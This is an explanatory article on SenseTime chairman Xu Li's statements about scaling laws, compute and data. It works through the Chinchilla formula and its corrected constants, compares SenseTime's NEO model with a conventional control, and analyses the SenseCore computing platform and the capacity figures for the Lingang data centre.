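# Xu Li on scaling laws, computing power and SenseTime's AI infrastructure

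## Who is Xu Li, and what is a scaling law?

Xu Li is a Chinese computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company SenseTime and is its executive chairman and chief executive. According to SenseTime's biography, Xu took two degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2010, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, and worked at Lenovo from 2013 to 2015. Xu's research was on images rather than language, and Xu's home page lists methods for smoothing, filtering and deblurring pictures. OpenCV, a free computer vision library, includes four of these algorithms, and two of the papers won test-of-time awards at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia.

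Academics in Hong Kong started SenseTime in 2014 and brought in Xu Li to commercialise their idea, according to Fortune's 2018 profile, *Xu Li*. The company first became known for facial recognition. By the time of the profile, it was valued at $4.5 billion and had more than 700 corporate clients. The Chinese government was a big customer for its surveillance systems, work that later led to US sanctions. In April 2023 SenseTime released SenseNova, its family of large AI models. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, is now the company's "core growth driver", according to its business update for the first nine months of the year (SenseTime, 2026). Revenue in those months rose 30.4% from a year earlier to 3.79 billion yuan.

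### The formula

Large models need far more hardware than facial recognition did. Xu Li's argument for buying it relies on the scaling law, which Xu has called crucial to reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, though definitions vary. A scaling law is an empirical formula that describes how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, training data and compute grow.

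This error is easiest to see in a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score the model, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, flip the sign, and average over a large body of text. This average is the loss, L. It would be zero if the text were perfectly predictable and the model predicted it perfectly. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

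The number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model trains on, D, together determine the compute used in a training run. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, a forward pass through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the parameters, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

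Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors were not the bottleneck. Under a power law, multiplying one of these by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size. Raising model size or data alone ran into diminishing returns. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

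That second number was much too low. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how a model's adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on the great majority of tests.

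Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on finite data. Compute has no separate term, and more of it lowers the loss only if it is used for more parameters or more tokens.

The published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

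### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, its parameter penalty is 406.4 divided by (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding both to E gives a loss of 1.94. The table repeats the calculation for larger budgets and for both sets of constants.

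| Training run | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly (221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens) | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Ten times the compute, all on parameters (700 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the compute, all on tokens (70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens) | 1.86 | 1.93 |
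| Unlimited parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Returns from additional compute diminish smoothly. With the 2022 constants and an even split, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, the next by 0.051 and the one after by 0.036. Because the gains never stop abruptly, people who believe in scaling can always point to a further one, but each takes about ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

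Adding compute without more data also lowers the loss only so far. If the stock of text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, no model, however large, gets below a loss of about 1.85 (1.89 with the newer constants). The formula's most practical consequence for a company planning a data centre is probably that, past some point, extra chips are worth little without extra data. Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one full pass of their dataset in each run, so the formula doesn't estimate how much a model gains from reading the same text again.

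In the row for tokens alone, the old constants misleadingly make putting everything into data look as good as an even split, and slightly better before rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the 2022 fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. Their corrected fit also gives about 20, so the practical advice still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found the guidance robust to several kinds of perturbation. The exact shape of the curve is less settled, since the formula proposed in *Skaling* (2026) mostly fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's.

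### PetaFLOPS: a rate, not a total

Compute in a scaling law means the total number of operations. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23. Data-centre operators usually quote a rate instead. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second, and 1,000 petaFLOPS make one exaFLOPS. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because research papers often write "FLOPs", with a small s, for the total.

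The total number of operations is a machine's speed multiplied by its running time. A machine running at one petaFLOPS for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations, a unit that Kaplan and colleagues call a petaFLOPS-day. Training Chinchilla took about 6,800 petaFLOPS-days. A data centre with a peak of one exaFLOPS would need about a week at full speed, but real jobs never reach the peak. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, it would need 17 days. A capacity figure in petaFLOPS is therefore a poor guide to how large a model someone trained, unless one also knows the utilisation, the length of the run and the share of the chips that worked on it.

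### Why lower loss is not AGI

No term in the formula refers to a task. L is an average over ordinary text, so a model can improve that average while staying the same or getting worse at a particular skill.

In practice, models with lower loss have tended to have broader abilities, which is the core of the case for scaling. The formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.03 to 0.06 below Gopher's, depending on the constants. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The gains were uneven, with Chinchilla doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Larger models' gains on structured reasoning can be marginal without further tuning for the task, according to *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025).

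An argument from the scaling law to AGI therefore needs a second premise that links loss to what a model can do, and the experiments behind the law do not supply it. Even a model that reached E would only be a perfect predictor of text like its training text, which would not show that it could run a laboratory. The curve also might not continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities measured over a controlled experimental family" and contrasts them with universal physical laws.

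### Scaling by trial and error

Everything above concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found other uses for compute, including reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reinforcement learning has coincided with large gains in reasoning, but how much of the gain it causes is still debated, according to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

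The curve has a different shape for reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour) and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems, which no amount of compute would have achieved with the old method.

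Predictions are less reliable outside the subject a model is trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held up well in mathematics but were brittle in coding and planning. They also compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range and diverged only afterwards. Scores from the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while those from a run that included coding problems flattened out. Training on mathematics also made the models worse at some other tasks.

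A factor of two is a short extrapolation. In one of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining, the largest experiments took 3 × 10^21 operations, and training Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as many. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning comes from games. The Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) predicted performance in two game environments at up to 100 times the compute of its smaller experiments. The predictions worked only after the researchers replaced the average game score, which did not extrapolate, with an Elo rating, a measure used in chess, computed from comparisons between agents. In one of the games, the best model size moved opposite to the expected direction for a while as compute grew. The researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

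### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also run the same model for longer on each question, which the literature calls test-time scaling. This can mean extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and choosing among them by voting or checking, or searching through partial solutions. These methods need different amounts of computation and fail in different ways, so *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating their budgets as interchangeable.

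The broad trend seems to hold. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four reasoning datasets. No single strategy was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best achievable result kept improving as the compute budget grew. This is weaker than a scaling law like Chinchilla's, because someone still has to find the right strategy for each model and difficulty level.

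A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but pays for the compute used to answer queries each time. This changes which model size is best. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) plans both budgets together for models that sample many answers to each question, and favours more training data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule does.

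## What has Xu Li said about scaling, compute and AGI?

Xu Li publicly argued for scaling first by focusing on computing power, and has since shifted towards data. Only part of the record is in Xu Li's own words. SenseTime's annual reports open with a statement from the chairman, Xu Li's title, but it is written as the company's "we", so it is safer to read it as the company's position than as Xu Li's own.

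### From computing power to the scaling law

The chairman's statement in SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* begins by claiming that AGI made significant progress that year, "driven by large computing power and large models". It mentions data only later, as something that training needs in large quantities. SenseTime also wrote of building towards "more powerful AGI capabilities", as if AGI already existed to some degree. By the usual definition it did not, so the claim makes more sense if "AGI" is read as general-purpose AI.

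A year later, SenseTime referred to the scaling law by name in the chairman's statement of its *Annual Report 2023*, published in April 2024. The statement says the law "plays a crucial role" on the way to AGI and that current models are "far from the upper limit". SenseTime expected more computing power and data to improve its SenseNova models further in 2024, and argued that its infrastructure of more than 10,000 GPUs would let the models keep improving.

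The statement offers little evidence. SenseTime wrote that SenseNova improves significantly every three months. Upgrades did come about that often on average, with four within a year of the first version, though one gap lasted about six months. But plotting a scaling curve would require the size, data and compute behind each version, not just release dates. SenseTime also credited the language gains in versions 2.0 and 3.0 to better training data, which is an improvement in quality rather than scale.

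The same statement has a short passage on safety, which covers cleaning and checking training data, testing models, and detecting or tracing generated content. SenseTime did not tie these controls to scaling or set a level of compute or capability at which stricter testing would begin. Its outlook on AGI, a page later, does not mention safety.

At the launch of SenseNova 5.0 on 23 April 2024, Xu Li said that the scaling law guides SenseTime as it develops three layers of ability: knowledge, reasoning and execution (company announcement, *SenseTime Leads the Way in Full-stack Cloud-to-Edge Deployment*, 2024). In the quoted remarks, he did not link any of the layers to parameters, data or compute. The pretraining formula presumably applies most directly to knowledge, since reasoning and execution depend more on later training and on tools.

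The company text around the quotation was bolder, calling the scaling law the most basic law of AI development. The Chinese version added that "emergence" (new abilities appearing in larger models) would come at unpredictable times. This is the closest SenseTime came to linking lower loss with broader ability. The unpredictability also weakens the case for planning around the law, because a company that can forecast its models' loss but not their abilities doesn't know what new abilities its next data centre will make possible.

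### The slowdown debate

In late 2024, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. All three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and multi-step inference, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that December in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks, but argued that scaling was continuing if one also counted the compute a model uses after training.

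Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the same curves show both steady improvement and a poor return on resources, so people on both sides could be right about the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by 5% with each doubling of parameters. At that rate, halving the loss would take 13 or 14 doublings, or roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in parameters.

It is unclear whether Xu Li replied directly to these reports. The closest he came was a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which did not mention the scaling law.

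### The 2025 speech: what a model learns from

In *A Decade of AI Evolution*, Xu Li (2025) asked where intelligence comes from. He said that algorithms and computing power were "certainly important", but that what the machine learns defines machine learning.

Xu Li then described the history of AI through the data it learned from. Early image recognition systems learned from images labelled by people. One person would need about 10 years to label the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet, the dataset used in the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision. Language models learn from text, which contains knowledge without needing labels. Xu Li put the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 750 billion tokens and estimated that one person would need 100,000 years to write it.

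Some of these figures are imprecise. The published transcript gives the increase as a thousandfold, but 100,000 years is ten thousand times 10 years. The token count also looks too high, since Hoffmann and colleagues list 300 billion tokens for GPT-3's training run. At Xu Li's implied pace of about 20,000 tokens a day, writing those would take 40,000 years, so the broad contrast still holds. A bigger problem is that human working hours don't measure how much a model can learn. Labelling a photograph takes seconds, but the photograph contains far more information than its label. Xu Li partly allowed for this by saying that there is far more image and video data than text, but that text is denser in knowledge.

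In the speech, Xu Li also said that language data was projected to run out by 2027 or 2028, and that people create content far more slowly than computing power grows. Under the scaling formula, extra chips make up for missing data only up to a point.

Xu Li did not name a source for the dates, but they fall in the middle of a well-known forecast. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that, if trends continued, developers would be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Xu Li's two-year window is more precise than that research supports.

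The forecast also covers only public text written by people, so it leaves out private documents, pictures and text generated by models. SenseTime had already used a large amount of synthetic data to train SenseNova 5.0. Liu Xiaojie's *LLMs Are Far From Reaching Technical Limits, Chinese AI Experts Say* reports that He Conghui, a scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, disputed the premise at a developer conference in February 2025. He Conghui said that the available data were not exhausted and that better data could let future models learn from less. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop either, and suggested synthetic data, learning from data-rich fields and more efficient use of data as ways to continue it.

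Xu Li's own proposals were similar. One was to train on images and text together, with long chains of reasoning that use both. Xu Li said that a SenseTime model trained this way had also improved significantly at text-only reasoning. That improvement would be important evidence that images can make up for missing text, but Xu Li gave no scores for it in the speech.

The other proposal was to learn from interaction with the physical world. Xu Li cited a 1963 experiment in which a rod joined two kittens, one free to move and the other able only to watch. Both saw the same things, but the one that moved learned much faster. For robots, this kind of experience is slow and costly to collect, and simulators don't match reality closely enough. Xu Li's answer was KaiWu, a SenseTime model launched that day, which generates driving video that stays consistent across seven camera angles.

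It is unclear how much a model can learn from video generated by another model. Generated video can show rare situations that are dangerous to film, such as two cars cutting in on each other. But it can also teach false physics, and Xu Li showed generated clips in which cars passed through one another. He did not say how far a small amount of real data could be extended with generated video. If it can be extended a lot, a shortage of data becomes a reason to buy more chips, because generating the missing data takes compute. That conclusion would suit SenseTime, which sells computing power, but Xu Li did not draw it in the speech.

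### NEO and the claim of one tenth

SenseTime's main attempt to fuse vision and language is an architecture called NEO. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Most vision-language models combine an image encoder and a language model that were trained separately. The encoder, trained on captioned pictures, turns an image into lists of numbers, and a small connector converts these into a form the language model can use. The encoder therefore largely determines which details of the picture reach the language model.

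NEO has no separate encoder. Two light layers turn each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and a single stack of layers then processes these tokens together with the words. Each word can draw only on what came before it, as in an ordinary language model, while patches of the same image can all draw on one another. NEO also tracks height and width separately from word order to preserve each patch's position in the picture.

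Diao and colleagues used Qwen3, a language model that Alibaba had already trained, for the language half of NEO and placed 6 or 12 new layers in front of it. They kept Qwen3's original weights fixed while the new parts learned to process images, then trained the whole model. NEO is "native" in that it has no separate encoder, but not in the stricter sense of learning from text and images together from the start.

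To test the design, the researchers built a control by attaching a conventional encoder to the same language model. They compared the models at two sizes on 13 benchmarks, six of which appear below.

| Benchmark | NEO, 2.2 billion parameters | Smaller control | NEO, 9 billion parameters | Larger control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 48.6 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
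| MMStar (visual reasoning) | 54.2 | 52.7 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 80.1 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 89.9 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 63.2 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 77.1 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 85.3 |

The smaller NEO beat its control on nine of the 13 benchmarks and tied on one. The larger NEO beat its control on only four, and it scored below the smaller NEO on documents and infographics. Diao and colleagues blame the training data for those lower scores. NEO's advantage shrank as the model grew, which weakens the case for scaling it up, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend and the larger model had fewer new layers.

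SenseTime claimed in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* that NEO reaches state-of-the-art performance with one tenth of the data and computing power of comparable models. The data figure probably comes from the paper's comparison of pretraining sets, in which NEO used 345 million image-text examples, while the control and InternVL3, a leading conventional model, each used more than 6 billion. NEO therefore used less than 6% as many examples, so "one tenth" understates the reduction in examples.

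The count makes NEO look better than it should, however, because most of the 6 billion examples appear to have gone into training the image encoder, which other developers can reuse without repeating that training. NEO also relied on the older approach, since InternVL2-8B, a conventional model, generated at least 5 million of NEO's training captions. "State of the art" is also an overstatement. At the larger size, InternVL3 scored 62.7 on MMMU, eight points above NEO, although reinforcement learning helped InternVL3.

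The paper offers much less support for the claim about computing power. Diao and colleagues report using 128 GPUs and list the number of training steps, but they don't give the total compute or a comparison with other models. Training on fewer examples usually takes less compute, but not necessarily ten times less.

### A new scaling law?

SenseTime published its 2025 results on 24 March 2026, according to Gasgoo's *SenseTime 2025 Revenue Exceeds 5 Billion Yuan* (2026). In the company's press release, Xu Li called the deep integration of language and vision the most effective way to push the boundaries of AI, and said SenseTime was "exploring a new 'Scaling Law' for multimodal intelligence". In its results announcement, the company promised that a model based on the second generation of NEO would lead the industry in validating such a law in the second quarter of 2026.

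A model fitting that description, which both interprets and generates images, followed in May. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) includes four curves in which an 8-billion-parameter version scores higher on image generation and editing tasks as it trains on more data. The curves support the claim that extra data kept helping, but they fall well short of a scaling law like Chinchilla's because they cover one model size and track benchmark scores rather than loss. The researchers fitted no formula to the curves, so they had no forecast to check against a larger run. The type and quality of the data also changed between stages of training, so quantity may not explain the whole gain.

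Better evidence existed almost a year before Xu Li's remark. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on text and images scale much like text-only ones, with slightly different exponents for different mixtures of data. This supports Xu Li's hope that scaling carries over to multimodal models, but not the idea that removing the encoder makes them scale better. Models with and without a separate image encoder performed about equally, and those without one had a slight advantage only at small compute budgets.

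NEO's own results broadly follow that pattern. *From Pixels to Words – Towards Native One-Vision Models at Scale* (2026) reports that a later version that handles video and multiple images "largely narrows the gap" to conventional models. This implies that some gap remained in May 2026.

Xu Li called the scaling law a guide in 2024, but a year later described language data, one of its main inputs, as close to running out, and by 2026 was looking for a new law. It would therefore be too strong to say Xu Li simply believes that scaling laws continue to hold. Xu Li also does not present compute as the core input. The 2022 annual report comes closest to that position, but it is company text. In the 2025 speech, Xu Li described compute as the fastest-growing input and said the shortage is of material for models to learn from.

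### Other Chinese developers

Other Chinese developers have disagreed more about whether scaling is worth the cost than about whether it works. At the February 2025 conference, Liu Hua, a vice president of the Shanghai start-up MiniMax, predicted two more leaps as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within two to three years, according to Liu Xiaojie. Liu Hua cited OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of progress. Both owe much of their reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, so the prediction did not depend on ever larger pretraining runs.

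Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was more pessimistic. In remarks carried by the investor site Longport, he said that the scaling law was slowing down and that his company had gone from believing in it to doubting it within a year. 01.AI stopped training super-large models in favour of cheaper, medium-sized ones, partly because Chinese start-ups have fewer chips and raise far less money than their American rivals.

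Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, another Chinese model developer, made the economic argument most clearly at a panel in January 2026. According to the translated transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang said that scaling "still brings value" but asked whether a tiny improvement could justify spending one or two billion dollars. The phrase about diminishing marginal returns comes from the newsletter's introduction, not from Tang. Tang proposed judging models by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. SenseTime makes the same kind of claim about NEO, so Tang and Xu Li are closer on efficiency than their language suggests.

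While Xu Li described a shortage of text, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a shortage of compute. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the panel, Lin said Chinese developers were already short of compute and used most of it for current projects, while companies such as OpenAI had plenty left for exploring new designs. Both accounts can be true, because computing power can outgrow the supply of text worldwide while Chinese companies still cannot get enough chips.

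## What are SenseCore and the Lingang data centre?

SenseCore is SenseTime's AI computing platform, and its main site is a data centre in Lingang, a development zone on the edge of Shanghai. SenseTime began spending heavily on the platform in 2018, about four years before ChatGPT made large language models a business.

### Before language models

Sheng Shiwei, a managing director at SenseTime, explains the decision in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth*. He says that few other companies needed to train large models at the time, and that SenseTime couldn't find enough interconnected computing power on the market. Documents from before ChatGPT broadly support his account, which matters because companies often claim foresight afterwards.

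The models were mostly for vision, and SenseTime's December 2021 prospectus describes a system for producing them in large numbers. City customers wanted software that could spot fires or collapsed roads, which are too rare to supply many training examples. SenseTime therefore trained a very large "base model" once, on varied data, and adapted it to each task with a little more data. Its staff developed 1,152 commercial models in 2019 and 9,673 in 2020. The original case for computing power was that it helped make thousands of narrow models cheaply, and it did not depend on a scaling law.

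Xu Li told investors in Bloomberg Technology's *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021) that production cost was the key to commercial use, and that 60% of the money from the share listing would therefore go into research and development, to build a centre for mass-producing AI models. One transcript site credits these words to both Xu Li and Xu Bing, another co-founder, but the video's description names Xu Li as the person Bloomberg interviewed.

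The listing raised $740 million, according to Verdict. Sixty per cent of that is $444 million, about half the cost of the Lingang centre, which was nearly finished by then.

### The layers of SenseCore

When Lingang opened, SenseTime (2022) described SenseCore as three layers: computing infrastructure, deep learning platforms and models.

The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the network as well as the chips. GPUs training one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

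Software in the middle layer assigns jobs to chips and divides up each job. A large model does not fit on one GPU. The software can place different layers of the model on different GPUs, split the arithmetic within a layer, or give copies of the model different batches of data. Large runs usually combine all three. According to SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024*, SenseCore does this automatically and can use 8-bit numbers for part of the training arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. SenseTime also claimed to train DeepSeek's models more efficiently than DeepSeek had reported, but gave no figure with the claim.

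The top layer consists of the models and the services built on them. Customers can rent raw computing power, a platform with training tools, or finished models that they fine-tune or query. SenseCore officially opened to industry customers in 2022, and in its results for that year SenseTime reported that eight key customers used 7,000 GPUs to train their own large models. That was about a quarter of its reported total, so even early on SenseTime could not use all of the platform's capacity for its own research.

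By 2026 the emphasis had moved from training models to running them, and SenseTime had started calling SenseCore a "Token Factory". In the third quarter SenseTime completed an inference cluster of about 10,000 accelerators of mixed types. It says the platform's average daily output rose from more than 2.4 trillion tokens in July to 6 trillion in October. This growth is good evidence of demand, but we can infer little from it about how large a model SenseTime could train.

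### Building Lingang

Construction of the Lingang data centre began in July 2020, and builders finished the main structure in 168 days, a local record according to Lin-gang Special Area's *SenseTime launches supercomputing center in Lin-gang*. The centre opened on 24 January 2022. Xu Li put the investment at 5.6 billion yuan (about $885 million), more than SenseTime's 2021 revenue of 4.7 billion yuan. According to the Shanghai government's article, that sum covered only the first phase, so the later expansion presumably cost extra. The site covers 130,000 square metres and holds 5,000 racks of computers, according to Verdict.

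The Lingang data centre had a design capacity of 3.74 exaFLOPS. According to SenseTime's 2021 results, the company already had 23 smaller clusters with a combined 1.17 exaFLOPS, which brought the total to 4.91 exaFLOPS.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the numerical precision. A chip performs many more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so the stated capacity of the same data centre can vary widely depending on which is used. A footnote in the opening announcement and the prospectus's *Glossary of Technical Terms* both define exaFLOPS without stating the precision.

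SenseTime stated the precision most clearly four years later, when its *Annual Report 2025* labelled a new total "FP16", meaning 16-bit. The early totals probably used 16-bit figures too. In early 2023 SenseTime reported 5,000 petaFLOPS (P) from 27,000 GPUs, an average of 185 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) each. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip of the period, peaks at 312 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic but 19.5 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

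### Operated, deployed or owned

Reported capacity grew nearly tenfold between early 2023 and August 2026.

| Date | Computing power | GPUs | SenseTime's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5,000P | 27,000 | Computing power "output" |
| March 2024 | 12,000P | 45,000 | GPUs "under operation" |
| August 2024 | 20,000P | 54,000 | Computing power "operational", GPUs "deployed" |
| March 2025 | 23,000P | – | "Operated by SenseCore" |
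| October 2025 | 25,000P | – | "Managed" nationwide |
| March 2026 | 40,400P | – | "Operational" (FP16) |
| August 2026 | 48,000P | – | "Under our operation", or "deployed" |

For August 2026, SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes the 48,000P as under the company's operation, while the press release from SenseTime (2026) calls the same total "deployed". The difference matters because a deployed machine may not yet be running anyone's jobs.

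The figures for August 2024, from SenseTime (2024), are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Capacity had risen by about 8,000P in five months, but the GPU count by only 9,000. Each new GPU would need a peak of nearly 900 teraFLOPS to account for the rise, more than three times the average in March. SenseTime may have added much faster chips or counted chips and capacity on different bases.

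None of these totals measures what SenseTime owns. It owns the Lingang AIDC, but it runs other sites with the three big telecom operators, asset management platforms and local partners in more than ten cities and regions. SenseTime contributes operating expertise, software and customer management to these sites. Some sites have shared owners. In Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen, SenseTime invested jointly with a local group in a centre with an initial capacity of 500P.

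Partner sites probably account for most of the recent growth. In spring 2024, Sheng placed 8.1 of SenseTime's 12 exaFLOPS (12,000P) at Lingang, or about two-thirds. By October 2025 the company's national total had passed 25,000P, and SenseTime's *Computing-Power-Electricity Synergy* described Lingang's battery system as serving computing power on a "10,000P-scale". If that is roughly Lingang's size, the centre's share had fallen to about 40%, and it had supplied only about 2,000P of the 13,000P added since early 2024. SenseTime owns the Lingang data centre but may not own every server in it.

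This arrangement lets SenseTime expand with less of its own money. It also means the 48,000P total is better evidence of the size of SenseTime's cloud business than of the resources behind SenseNova.

### What one training run can use

For training, the most useful figure is the number of chips that can work on one job without wasting much time. SenseTime said in its 2023 annual report that it could link up to 10,000 GPUs with 90% "acceleration efficiency". This presumably means that they do as much work as 9,000 GPUs would with no coordination losses, although SenseTime did not define the baseline. Acceleration efficiency is different from utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that the GPUs reach. If a small group of GPUs has 45% utilisation, 90% efficiency at the larger scale lowers that to about 40%.

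Reliability matters almost as much, because GPUs in a large run usually work in sync. One failed part can stop all of them, and the job then restarts from its last saved copy. A single large cluster can have hundreds of thousands of components, according to Zhuang in *Inside Shanghai's "10,000-GPU clusters"*, which describes a state-backed centre elsewhere in the city. Dust on an optical connector can destabilise the whole system, so installers at that centre expose the parts to air for only a few seconds.

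SenseTime said in the same report that its infrastructure could train for more than 30 days without disruption, and that diagnosis and recovery took half an hour after a failure. Thirty days without disruption would be remarkable on 10,000 GPUs. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a 10,000-GPU cluster would stop about 140 times in a month, and half-hour recoveries would take up about a tenth of that time. SenseTime did not say how many GPUs the 30-day figure covers, and a smaller job would fail much less often.

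It is possible to estimate how much training this hardware could support. Suppose all 12,000P had run for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

12,000 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The largest linked cluster had 10,000 of the 45,000 GPUs. If these ran at average speed, the cluster could do 22% of the full system's total, or 2.8 × 10^24 operations. The table compares these totals with the operations used to train two models. The Llama figure comes from applying the 6ND rule to Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

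| Training run or hardware | Operations | Time on the 10,000-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6 days |
| 10,000-GPU cluster for 30 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 30 days |
| All 12,000P for 30 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| All 48,000P for 30 days | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 months |

In 2024, SenseTime's total computing power was enough, on paper, to train the equivalent of one of the year's largest openly released models in about three months. Its biggest cluster alone would have needed over a year. A single training run could not use the full total because the GPUs were spread across several cities, with much slower links between sites than within them, and because paying customers were using many of the GPUs.

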